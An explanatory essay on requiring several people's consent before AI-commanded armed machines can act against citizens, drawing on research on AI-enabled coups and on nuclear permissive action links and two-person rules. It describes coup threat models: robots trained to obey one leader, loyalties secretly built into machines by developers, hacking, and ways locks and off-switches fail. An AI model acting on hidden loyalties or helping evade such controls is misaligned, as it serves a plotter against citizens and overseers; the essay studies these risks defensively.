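# Requiring several people's consent before automated forces can be used against citizens

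## What is multi-party authorization, and why apply it to automated forces?

Multi-party authorization is a rule or mechanism that prevents an action from starting until several separate people or institutions approve it. A bank vault that two employees must open together is a familiar example. Since 2025, a few writers on artificial intelligence have proposed applying the same arrangement to automated forces. These are armed or coercive machines, and the AI that commands them, when they can act without a human carrying out each order. The writers worry that a head of state or a general could turn such machines on protesters, opponents or a parliament without winning over the officers and soldiers whose help that has always required. If the machines could not act until several people agreed, the leader would still have to win some people over.

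### The people an order passes through

An order to use force at home normally passes from a leader through ministers, senior officers and commanders to soldiers and police. Anyone who receives it can refuse it, delay it, ask for it in writing or tell a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI might slowly weaken human influence over institutions, describes two resulting restraints. Security forces can decline particular orders, collectively or individually. And if a government does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, they may overthrow it or let someone else do so. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 post from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, gives the example of South Korea's 2024 martial-law crisis, in which commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse.

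Soldiers do not refuse reliably, though. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discusses why in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, no soldier wants a bloodbath within the army, so most try to join the winning side, and plotters capture radio stations to look like winners. A tenth of an army can carry out a coup if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think. In a mature democracy, soldiers' guesses about each other protect the government, because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. A leader there who wants to break the law cannot know how many people may refuse.

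Machines can replace these intermediate people, who could question, delay or refuse an order. The result is a *flattened chain of command*, and it can come about without anyone planning a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one way this could happen. Tension with a rival power rises, and the army buys AI-controlled robots in a hurry. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander in chief, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority in a conflict. In the interview, Davidson adds that under current law it might be completely legal to program military robots to follow the head of state's instructions alone. He thinks it would be enough for a tenth of the machines to obey the plotter if the rest default to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

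The full version of this needs machines that can fully replace soldiers. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei noted that the drones in the Russia-Ukraine war were not yet fully autonomous. (Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so this is a supplier's view.) AI may remove layers of human command before it replaces infantry. According to Forethought's 2026 post, Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped with the US raid on Maduro in Venezuela and with targeting in the fighting with Iran. Forethought warns that such general-purpose systems, which no specific rule governs in the US military, could eventually command entire battalions.

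### Keys, thresholds and two kinds of control

A *key-holder* is a person or institution whose approval counts towards the number required. The *threshold*, written k-of-n, is the number k of approvals needed from n key-holders. Under a 3-of-5 rule, any three key-holders can authorize an action, and any three can block it by refusing, since at most two approvals remain. In general, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. A president who holds one of the five keys and has two loyal allies among the other key-holders can already meet the threshold, so judging how much protection a threshold gives requires knowing who the key-holders are and who chose them.

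In nuclear weapons control, *positive control* is assurance that a weapon works when properly ordered, and *negative control* is assurance that it does not work otherwise. Requiring more approvals for automated forces strengthens negative control but usually weakens positive control, because each additional approver may be asleep, dead or out of contact when a legitimate order has to go out. Forethought's 2026 post favors safeguards that take little away from military capability, because they would protect little if the democracy lost to a foreign rival.

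The other distinction is between *authorizing*, which gives permission to act, and *enabling*, which makes the act physically possible. A constitution may reserve to parliament the power to authorize troops in the streets, but a general with a loyal battalion can still send them. Human soldiers narrow this gap because they may refuse an order that plainly lacks authority. Machines that obey whoever sits at the console provide no such check. A multi-party rule that exists only on paper governs authorizing but not enabling, so stronger versions of the proposal require the machine itself to verify the approvals and not to operate without them.

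### One order, three chains

Suppose a president who has postponed an election orders the army to clear twenty thousand people from the square outside parliament by midnight.

In a human chain of command, the defense minister asks for the president's order in writing, and the chief of staff asks the legal office for an opinion. The brigade commander, unsure whether the other brigades will move, reports trouble with transport. A lieutenant texts a cousin who works at a newspaper. At midnight the square is still full, and the country knows what the president wanted. None of these people has acted heroically, and most of them might well obey a second, firmer order in the morning.

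In the flattened chain, the president gives the same instruction to a command AI, which plans the operation and divides it among four hundred armed drones and ground robots. The software prompts for human confirmation, and an officer the president picked for the post taps the screen. The machines set off within minutes, and nobody outside the chain learns of the order before the people in the square do.

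The machines could have a lock that needs all three of its keys, held by the president, the speaker of parliament and a judge. A request has to state the place, the hours and the kind of force, and the robots check for all three approvals before they accept any task inside the country. If the president approves but the speaker does not, the robots stay in their depot. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the president would need only a friendly judge to send them out. Even with the 3-of-3 rule, the president could still threaten the speaker, send whatever human police will go, or describe the crowd as foreign infiltrators in the hope that the lock will treat the job as defense against an invasion.

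The three-key requirement restores much less of the check on force than automation removed. Hundreds of people in the brigade might have refused to act, and some of them would have been able to see the crowd when they had to decide. Under the three-key requirement, only two people besides the president can refuse, and they make that decision by reviewing a form.

### Where in the process consent can come

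The hypothetical lock required approval for a mission. Lawmakers or designers could require approval at an earlier or later stage instead, and the stage they choose determines how much the key-holders know and how much they control.

| Point of consent | What the key-holders approve | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a system | The type of machine, its supplier, whose orders it accepts | Where anyone later sends it |
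| Deploying it | Placing machines with a unit or in a region | The tasks the unit gives them |
| Starting a mission | One task, with limits of place, time and force | Each decision to fire or detain |
| Each use of force | A single shot, strike or arrest | Little, if there is time to look |

Requiring consent at purchase allows months of debate, but a legislature's vote to buy robots for guarding a border does not by itself give it a say over their later use in the capital. Requiring consent for each use of force comes closest to the check that soldiers provided when they could refuse to fire on a crowd. But it gives up most of the speed that makes armies want these machines, and a key-holder who gets four hundred requests in an hour will probably stop reading them.

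Requiring consent at the start of a mission is the compromise, but it raises the problem of how much one approval covers. NSCAI, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, argued that once a human has authorized an attack on a target or group of targets, the later steps can run autonomously without any loss of human accountability. In its view, the number of steps depends on how uncertain the system's behavior is, how grave the threat is and how much time there is. A weapon that spends an extended period in a rapidly changing place, such as a city, may need more frequent authorization. The commission was concerned with who is accountable for lethal engagements, and its test does not cover whether the person authorizing them is trying to seize power. Its point about cities still applies to domestic use, since a crowd in a square can change within minutes. An approval for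 domestic use that named no place and never expired would be equivalent to consent at deployment.

### Approval to start and a power to stop

Several proposals that sound like multi-party authorization let other people stop an automated force but leave one person able to start it. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, suggests that a legal review panel or the judiciary might have access to an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. Forethought's 2025 report also wants a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving as its makers hoped. Davidson, in the AXRP interview, imagines one company's AI controlling a robot while a second company's AI can shut it down.

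The two arrangements differ in what happens when a key-holder does not respond. If machines need approval to start, a key-holder who is unaware, frightened, locked up or offline counts as a refusal, and the machines do not move. If key-holders can only switch the machines off, the same silence lets the machines carry on. A leader who faces only an off-switch therefore gains from secrecy and speed, and from cutting the judges' telephone lines. But an off-switch sacrifices far less positive control, because an army does not have to wait for a panel before answering an attack. The 2025 report mentions approval by several senior officials "with possible judicial vetoes". Such a veto could be either kind of check, depending on whether the order waits for the court or takes effect while the court considers it.

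Under a flat ban, no number of signatures is enough to authorize the prohibited use. Amodei would prohibit the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally including their use by law enforcement. The 2025 report suggests, "more speculatively", a hard line against AI weapons firing on citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any insurrection by humans. But even with a ban, somebody has to be able to update the software that recognizes a citizen or a border, so there is still the question of how many people must agree to an update.

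### Why "a human in the loop" is not enough

Discussions of military AI often offer a simpler assurance, that a human will stay in the loop. The think tank TRENDS Research defines this in the usual way, as requiring a human to approve or initiate any decision to target or engage. The officer who tapped the screen in the flattened chain met that requirement. Because it takes only one person, regardless of who appointed them, a loyal subordinate can always satisfy it, and presumably the leader could too.

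*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls the phrase "too thin" because a person's presence somewhere in the chain does not preserve human authority. It asks for four properties instead: authorized staff can reject the model's recommendations; they can trace which model, data and rules produced them; ambiguous or grave cases go automatically to a higher level of review; and no model output can trigger force by itself. These would make for a much better loop, but they are meant to protect human authority from the machine, not citizens from the human in charge. One obedient officer could operate a system with all four properties. The third might even make a domestic crisis worse, because it would send hard cases up the hierarchy to the leader who gave the order.

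Evidence also suggests that a single overseer can be present and do nothing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems that states have used, from license-plate readers in the United States to China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, and found that weak compliance by users can nullify human oversight. It calls accountability processes that lack meaningful enforcement "symbolic safeguards". The study is qualitative, relies on public documents and does not test authorization requirements for automated forces, so it gives some reason to doubt human overseers in general but little evidence about how several independent signers would behave.

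Multi-party authorization requires key-holders who are independent of one another, not just more of them. Whatever leads one to approve (a threat, a bribe, a false report of an invasion) must not also lead the others to approve. Engineers call the opposite case a common-cause failure, in which one event makes several safeguards fail together. If three generals owe their posts to the same president, requiring all three to approve gives little more protection than requiring one.

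### Where the proposal comes from

The fullest statement of this idea is still in Forethought's 2025 report, which recommends that governments let no single person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It describes two ways to do this. One keeps the existing hierarchy but replaces whole units with lower-ranking officers who each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets a large group of weapons act together but requires several people to approve its orders before they take effect. Bigger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Only this second approach is multi-party authorization in the strict sense.

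The report also describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: a command structure that favors one person, loyalties that a developer has secretly built into the machines, hacking, and the rapid, secret construction of a private force. It proposes distributed control only against the first. A robot with a hidden loyalty could ignore an authorization requirement, and a force built in secret would not be subject to one. The authors say they have "significant uncertainty" about which rules would work best, and concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend.

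The idea has gained little detail since. Forethought's 2026 post notes that only a Defense Department directive, which the department could rescind at any time, governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and it calls for rules that would make such weapons harder to use against domestic opposition. It lists multi-party authorization schemes in a parenthesis, alongside technical guardrails, limits on how much autonomous force one human may command, and geofencing (confining a machine to a set area). The author presents these as ideas for more people to think through. Amodei, whose main fear is too few "fingers on the button", goes only as far as suggesting that oversight might involve branches of government other than the executive.

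The direct literature amounts to a few paragraphs from one institute and the head of one AI company. Neither proposes a threshold, lists the offices that should hold keys, or specifies which orders would need approval. Neither explains how a robot would tell a genuine approval from a forged one, or what should happen when half the key-holders are out of reach in a war. People who build and guard nuclear weapons have had to answer most of these questions in practice, so their answers are the natural place to look first.

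## How do codes and two-person rules control nuclear weapons?

In November and December 1960, a party from the US Congress toured NATO bases in Europe to see how American forces guarded the nuclear weapons there. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along. In Germany, according to *Harold M. Agnew*, Garwin's (2015) memoir of his friend, the party found American bombs on German-owned fighters with German pilots, ready to take off at short notice. The only safeguard against a pilot deciding to start a war alone was an American soldier at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle, whose job was to shoot before the plane left the ground.

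American law required the United States to keep possession of these weapons. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1962, Representative Chet Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that this had become "token custody". Holifield said the committee had wanted an electronic device with its master control in American hands, in case someone seized the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Turkey's army had taken power in 1960. Committee staff told the State Department that the leaders of an army coup there might seize a badly protected weapon, according to a declassified memorandum that the National Security Archive quotes. So one early purpose of the nuclear lock was to keep nuclear weapons from people staging a coup, though the feared plotters were officers of an allied army.

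A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. Agnew worked with Donald Cotter of the Sandia weapons laboratory on such a lock for every nuclear weapon on foreign soil. Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had called for a similar lock in 1958, though Agnew didn't learn this until 2012. According to Garwin, Agnew and Cotter first named theirs the "preventive action link". The military disliked both the name and the device, and "preventive" was changed to "permissive".

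### What Kennedy ordered

President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 on June 6, 1962. The order, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike. Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, had set out four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

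1. stop a single deranged person;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during a crisis or a battle;
4. make the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized them.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly met the first aim. The fourth would need weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed those yet. He offered five programs of increasing scope. Kennedy chose the widest, which was due to be finished in August 1964 and to cost about $23 million. Garwin, who helped rush the program through the White House, puts the cost at $140 million, which he and his colleagues worked out only afterwards from a price of $20,000 per lock for 7,000 weapons.

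Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs for years, thinks the generals misread Kennedy's order as a sign that he distrusted his own officers. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) writes that they saw Kennedy as young, inexperienced and too liberal, and took the locks as an insult. In his view, the actual worries were the host countries and the chance that Warsaw Pact troops would overrun a base. The committee's complaints support this reading, since nearly all of them concern allies. But Wiesner's third aim and the program Kennedy picked also cover American forces. Holifield complained that the White House had gone further than the committee intended, and saw no need for locks on weapons "completely in our own hands".

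Wiesner also noted that commanders could keep the codes at any level of command they liked. In an emergency they could release the codes to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the same readiness and control as in 1962. A lock requires the consent of whoever has the code, and a government can change who that is without altering the hardware.

### Inside the lock

The designs of PALs are secret, though their outline is public. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, searched the open literature for lessons about computer security and admitted that he still didn't know anything definite about how PALs work.

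The simplest early versions were mechanical combination locks. On some bombs the lock covered a socket, and the weapon would not arm until someone opened the lock and put a plug into the socket. Later combination locks had more digits, so that two people could each learn half of the number. This is called *split knowledge*, and it amounts to a 2-of-2 threshold, but a leaky one. A person who knows two digits of a four-digit combination has only 100 possibilities left to try, and with enough time alone beside the weapon could try them all. (Modern split-key cryptography avoids this, because one share by itself reveals nothing about the rest.)

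Engineers then moved to electromechanical switches, which they sorted into lettered categories. Category A took a four-digit code from a portable box that the crew plugged into a missile warhead. Category B let a pilot enter the code from the cockpit. Category C had six digits and a limit on wrong attempts. Category D accepted several codes, so one transmission could unlock a whole group of weapons, while another code served only for training or disabled the weapon. Category F used twelve digits. Longer codes and fewer allowed attempts both make a thief less likely to guess the code. With g guesses at a d-digit code, the thief succeeds with probability g/10^d, so ten guesses give a one in a thousand chance against four digits and a one in a hundred billion chance against twelve.

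A thief might also try to bypass the lock by rewiring the weapon. A competent technician could have done this with the first locks, so designers buried later ones deep inside. A 1961 prototype had a connector that anyone could reach, but its decoder was so far inside that reaching it meant taking the bomb apart. The decoder kept the arming circuits disconnected until the right signal arrived. Starting the same year, scientists at the Livermore laboratory tried to make the weapon ruin itself when someone interfered with it, rather than make the lock indestructible. Garwin writes that after too many wrong codes, such a weapon locks permanently and has to go back for remanufacture.

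Bellovin draws two rules from this. The first is to find the one path that every use of the weapon must take and block that path. The second is to keep the vital secret out of the weapon, so that someone who steals one and takes it apart does not learn how to arm it.

### Accidents are a separate problem

Nuclear weapons also contain devices against fire, lightning and crashes, and these are easy to confuse with locks. Environmental sensors prevent arming until the weapon has gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. A "strong link" shields the detonators from stray current. A "weak link" fails early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the shielding gives way. Another device requires a particular 24-bit signal that no plausible accident would produce.

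Bellovin points out that that signal pattern is unclassified. Keeping it secret would not make an accident such as a fire any less likely to produce it, but a person can look it up, so the safety device does little to prevent misuse. Accidents and misuse also call for different kinds of proof. Agnew's standard for accidents was that, over a weapon's normal life, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of high explosive must be less than one in a billion. It seems hard to estimate a similar probability that someone will defeat a lock, because attackers look for weaknesses the designers missed.

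The distinction matters for automated forces because much ordinary robot safety work is about preventing accidents. Software that keeps a robot from mistaking a camera for a rifle doesn't protect people from a commander who has identified the crowd correctly and wants to use force against it.

### A Minuteman launch, step by step

The United States has kept Minuteman missiles in silos since the early 1960s. Two officers in an underground launch center normally look after ten of them. They work under a *two-person rule*, which means that no one may perform a critical act alone.

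*Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016) describes how, when the shift changes, the two arriving officers check the control panels for broken seals and count the launch keys and code documents. They then shut the keys and documents in a small red box with two combination locks of their own, so neither can open it without the other. The departing crew also hands over two revolvers, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*.

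A launch order reaches the crew as an alarm and a coded message. The officers copy the message onto a template, check that it is complete and in the proper form, and confirm that parts of it match the codes in sealed documents called authenticators. The codes for a launch work only once and stay hidden in a container until the crew needs them. If someone damages the container, those codes become invalid and the crew has to use another set.

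The officers then take the two keys from the red box and enable the missiles. Since 1977, they have done this by dialing in an unlock code that arrives with the order. In *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese, writing for the Air Force, interviews an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The order's authentication codes show that someone has authorized the launch, and its unlock code physically enables it.

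Next the officers strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the codes, the deputy repeats them, and they turn their keys together. The switches are 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*. The crew's key turn counts as one vote, and the missiles won't launch without another from a second launch center or an airborne command post. The whole sequence took less than five minutes on the Minuteman II, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*.

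The separated keys are the most famous safeguard and possibly the weakest. From what Bellovin has read, launch officers everywhere found ways for one person to turn both keys. Requiring a second vote from another site seems more secure, because a rogue officer would need accomplices there.

The arrangement makes a launch much harder to stop than to carry out. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centers. If votes from any two are sufficient, four centers have to refuse before the order fails, and even that may not be enough. Wiese reports that other centers can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, and that an aircraft can launch the missiles if every crew on the ground is compromised.

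Missile crews are trained to carry out a valid launch order automatically, and no one asks them whether the launch is a good idea. Missile officers had a saying that if the cook brings a launch message down with lunch, and it authenticates, you act on it. The Air Force's reliability program screens out people who might launch without an order and people who might hesitate to turn the key. US Strategic Command calculates the probability that crews will carry out a valid order, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The second officer is there to confirm that the order is genuine. A lock on domestic force would need key-holders willing to refuse a genuine order, and the Minuteman system provides no model for that.

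### Slow spread, and eight zeros

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the program ahead of nearly everything else, but it still took decades. In 1974 two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger discovered that many of the smaller American weapons had no PAL. In 1981 about half of the US weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

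Bellovin dates the first coded controls on submarine missiles to about 1997. Before that, the Navy relied on procedure, and a launch took several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. It did so because foreign troops do not get near the weapons and radio barely reaches a submerged boat. Over the slowest link, which carries one bit a minute, a twelve-digit code would take about forty minutes to arrive. For most of the Cold War, the check on a submarine captain was therefore the need for many people to cooperate, which automation threatens to remove from armies.

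The Minuteman force got its locks early, but people still dispute whether they provided any real protection. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had secretly set the code to eight zeros, and that the launch checklist required crews to check that no other digits had been dialed in. By his account, the command worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about the locks delaying an authorized one. Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defense secretary, learned this from Blair in 2004 and angrily asked who had authorized it.

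When the story resurfaced, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon about it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon flatly denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman. According to a fuller version of the reply in Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force added that crews must first enable the missile and then, in a separate process, command it from two launch centers, with codes that the centers do not store.

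Blair (2015) answered with Air Force documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the code wheels, and its launch checklist has the crew turn a switch, with no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds that step. Blair also quotes Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which records a plan to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the center.

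That last document seems to me to settle the part that matters.

It comes from the Air Force itself, and it means that before the change a crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles. Both sides could be right about the zeros if the panel stored a secret code and sent it whenever someone turned the switch. Eight zeros would then have been only the dial's resting position. The difference matters little for control, since the crew needed no outside code in either case. The Air Force's description to Congress fits the system as it stood after 1977.

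The change came partly because Strategic Air Command wanted to use fewer crews and let one officer sleep during a shift, which broke the two-person rule. Nuclear Companion reports that the program cut crew numbers by a third, and that new equipment had to prevent the one officer still awake from launching alone. Blair says officers had been sleeping on duty all along, and also credits his own lobbying for the new codes. The change is the closest nuclear parallel to the proposal for automated forces, because the Air Force replaced a waking officer with a coded lock. The lock could serve as a check only because the code was kept somewhere else.

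### Why the generals came around

The military's main objection, which Lemnitzer had put to the committee in 1962, was that American troops could be left with weapons that did not work if a nuclear blast destroyed a headquarters or cut its communications. This fear was reasonable, because the congressional party had found one base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris.

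The new name helped, but the better argument was that locks let commanders put weapons in places that had been too risky before. Garwin writes of an Air Force commander who realized that with PALs he could deploy his weapons more widely. Bellovin makes the same point about battlefield weapons, which generals could now move close to the front without giving the Soviets a usable bomb if they broke through. In exchange, each weapon became slightly less certain to fire on command.

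Armies might accept locks on robots for a similar reason, if the same mechanism kept captured or hacked machines from working for the enemy. Such locks would also fit Forethought's preference for safeguards that reduce military capability very little. But the army could hold all the codes itself for this purpose, so a general would still have no reason to give one to a parliament.

### From warheads to robots

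Several of the engineering ideas would transfer fairly directly to robots. A robot could stay inert until a code arrives with the order, need a second approval from a distant site, and disable itself if someone opens the wrong panel. The testing routine is worth copying too. Minuteman crews use the real inhibit code to check every day that they can block a launch, but they test the enabling mechanism with a dummy code that cannot arm anything.

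The United States needed more than twenty years to fit proper locks to some thousands of weapons in Europe, and an army could own far more drones than that. A $20,000 lock would cost more than many of the drones it protected. Electronics are much cheaper now, so issuing the codes, and changing them whenever a drone goes missing or a key-holder leaves office, would probably be the larger burden. Wiesner expected managing codes to be either very simple or very complex, depending on how many different codes commanders used and where they kept them. Using one code for every drone would be simplest, but anyone who obtained that code could unlock the whole force.

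Ground robots would also be used every day. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since permissive action links (PALs) were introduced, so these locks have hardly ever obstructed anyone. Missile crews found shortcuts even in a job where they almost never had to do anything. A lock on ground robots would have to open for patrols, exercises, floods and repairs, and each opening would give a tired officer a reason to look for a shortcut.

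Bellovin's advice to block the one mandatory path suits a bomb, which does one dangerous thing and needs current at its detonators to do it. Designers could lock the firing circuit of a robot's gun in much the same way. But a robot uses the same motors to shove people out of a square as it does to deliver water. A lock that allows the delivery and forbids the shoving needs software to tell the two tasks apart.

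The nuclear precedent is weakest on software. The officers in Wiese's article describe the Minuteman system as off the grid, and so old that most modern computers cannot connect to it. Robots receive software updates, and anyone who can install an update may be able to delete the lock. Robot hardware is also easier to replace. Rebuilding a disabled warhead requires a weapons plant, but a disabled drone may need only a new circuit board. Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads whose codes were in Moscow, and bypassing those codes was a harder task than a government would face in bypassing the locks on robots from its own factories.

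The codes also protect the top of the hierarchy from the people below it. Bellovin notes that the missile locks were meant to restrain launch crews, while senior officers had access to the numbers. The Soviet Union relied on what he calls three-party control, by the military, the KGB and a political officer. These were separate organizations, but they all answered to the same leadership. The mechanism would also work with code holders outside the hierarchy, and Wiesner's numbers could have gone to a judge as easily as to a general. But in the American system a launch order starts with the president alone, and the codes further down serve to prove that the order is the president's.

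## Do nuclear controls restrain the leader at the top?

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force was training to launch Minuteman nuclear missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown helicopters in Vietnam and expected to be promoted to lieutenant colonel. During the course, he asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president".

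The Air Force took Hering off the course. When no answer satisfied him, he asked for other duties, and the Air Force moved to discharge him for "failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership". It told the board of inquiry that a launch officer does not need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975 and became a truck driver.

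This case is well documented. The *New York Times* reported the board's recommendation in January 1975, the journalist Ron Rosenbaum wrote about it in *Harper's* in 1978, and Hering told the story himself on the radio program *Radiolab* in 2017. What he would have done with a real order is still in dispute. General Russell Dougherty maintained that Hering always attached conditions to turning the key. Hering says he had always been willing to obey, though with a troubled conscience.

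The Air Force could not give him a good answer because nobody below the president was responsible for asking his question. The two-person rules and codes restrict crews and commanders, but the president has *sole authority*, the power to order an action without anyone else's consent.

### What everyone else checks

According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the president can order a nuclear launch without the agreement of the generals or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The president can first confer with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other commanders. A military aide stays close by with a satchel, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of war plans. To give the order, the president uses codes from a card known as the "biscuit" to prove their identity to the Pentagon. The military then transmits the order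 and carries it out.

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his role in a nuclear launch in a 2021 memorandum to Congress. He wrote that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure that the president was "fully informed" about its consequences.

Even the check on identity has lapsed at times. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that after the 1981 assassination attempt, hospital staff threw away Ronald Reagan's clothes with the card still in them. The FBI found it in a trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months.

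Officers have some room for judgment because they are required to obey only legal orders, and the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. No one in the chain of command has the authority to stop a legal strike because it is a terrible idea.

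The usual defense of this arrangement is that the president would have little time to respond to an attack. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes and missiles from nearby submarines in half that, which by some estimates leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, called the system "designed for speed and decisiveness". The short warning time is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, but a much weaker reason to let one person start a nuclear war, since a president planning a first strike may have days to consult. The United States has never ruled out striking first, and the same procedure covers first strikes and retaliation.

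### A restraint on generals

The president's sole authority over nuclear use began partly as a way of controlling the military. In July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Japan that went to General Carl Spaatz. Knight-Boyle finds that President Truman had no part in starting the process that led to the directive, and thinks this exclusion was probably a major reason he took control of nuclear use that August. The National Security Council wrote the rule down in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. Knight-Boyle thinks the rule rests largely on policy tradition. John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision, and that "History had given him this power."

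Bruce Blair, the former launch officer who revealed the eight zeros, criticized the launch procedure for years. But in the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, he considered it a virtue that the procedure takes the decision out of military hands. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, earlier reforms guarded against rogue commanders and mistakes, while current proposals are meant to prevent an unwise first strike.

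A government could easily copy the older reforms when it buys automated forces. A rule that only the president may send armed robots into a city would stop a mutinous general and look like strict control. But it would give the president the power that multi-party authorization is supposed to divide.

### Schlesinger's reported instruction

In the summer of 1974, with Nixon facing impeachment and drinking heavily, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders not to carry out presidential orders, especially nuclear ones, without consulting him first. In some accounts, they could consult Secretary of State Henry Kissinger instead.

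The evidence for Schlesinger's instruction is weaker than the evidence for Hering's case. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) describes the accounts as second-hand, though plausible given Nixon's condition and his aides' worries. The instruction was also never tested. Schlesinger had no legal power to intervene between the president and the forces, so a general who received a nuclear order from Nixon would have had to choose whether to obey Nixon or Schlesinger.

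If the story is true, Schlesinger made a second person's consent necessary just by asking for it. This was possible because the president's order had to pass through people who could understand why he was asking and keep quiet about it. If machines replaced those people and checked only the president's code, they would carry out the order regardless of what the defense secretary had said.

On January 8, 2021, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, because she was similarly worried that President Trump might act recklessly with nuclear weapons. In a memorandum that September, Milley claimed no role in authorizing a launch. Informal restraint depends on who holds office, and officials can't openly claim a power to refuse when the law gives them none.

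### Adding consent at the top

In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017), a political scientist and a law professor at Columbia University, proposed making such a check official. They worried that a president might order a first strike without adequate thought and the military might comply. They also worried that officers might refuse an order because they doubted it was genuine or thought it wrong, and so damage civilian control of the military.

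Under one proposal, a first strike would need two certifications besides the president's authenticated order. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning that it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a designee. The certifications would also make it harder for a hacker, or an unstable aide carrying the nuclear briefcase, to send a false order.

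This is a 3-of-3 threshold, but the defense secretary's certificate, as worded, covers only the order's authenticity, which everyone below the president already checks. Only the attorney general would examine the order's content, and only for legality. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair described a stricter version in which the attorney general would also have to certify that no alternative would be sufficient, which comes much closer to judging whether the strike is wise.

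The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposes that the Pentagon's war room send a launch order only after two other high-level officials confirm it. *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, suggests reviewing strike options earlier, when they are prepared. Each option would go through full policy and legal review and need approval from the defense secretary, who would consult the secretary of state, the attorney general and others. Reviewers would have plenty of time, but they wouldn't know the crisis in which a president might use the option.

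### Requiring a declaration of war

Other proposals would let Congress decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to prohibit nuclear use without a declaration of war (Whitlark 2019). Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have pursued the same idea since 2016. According to the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017), the first version was introduced during Barack Obama's presidency and was meant to apply to all presidents.

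The current Senate bill, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, would bar federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. A strike would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had confirmed to the president that there had been a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies.

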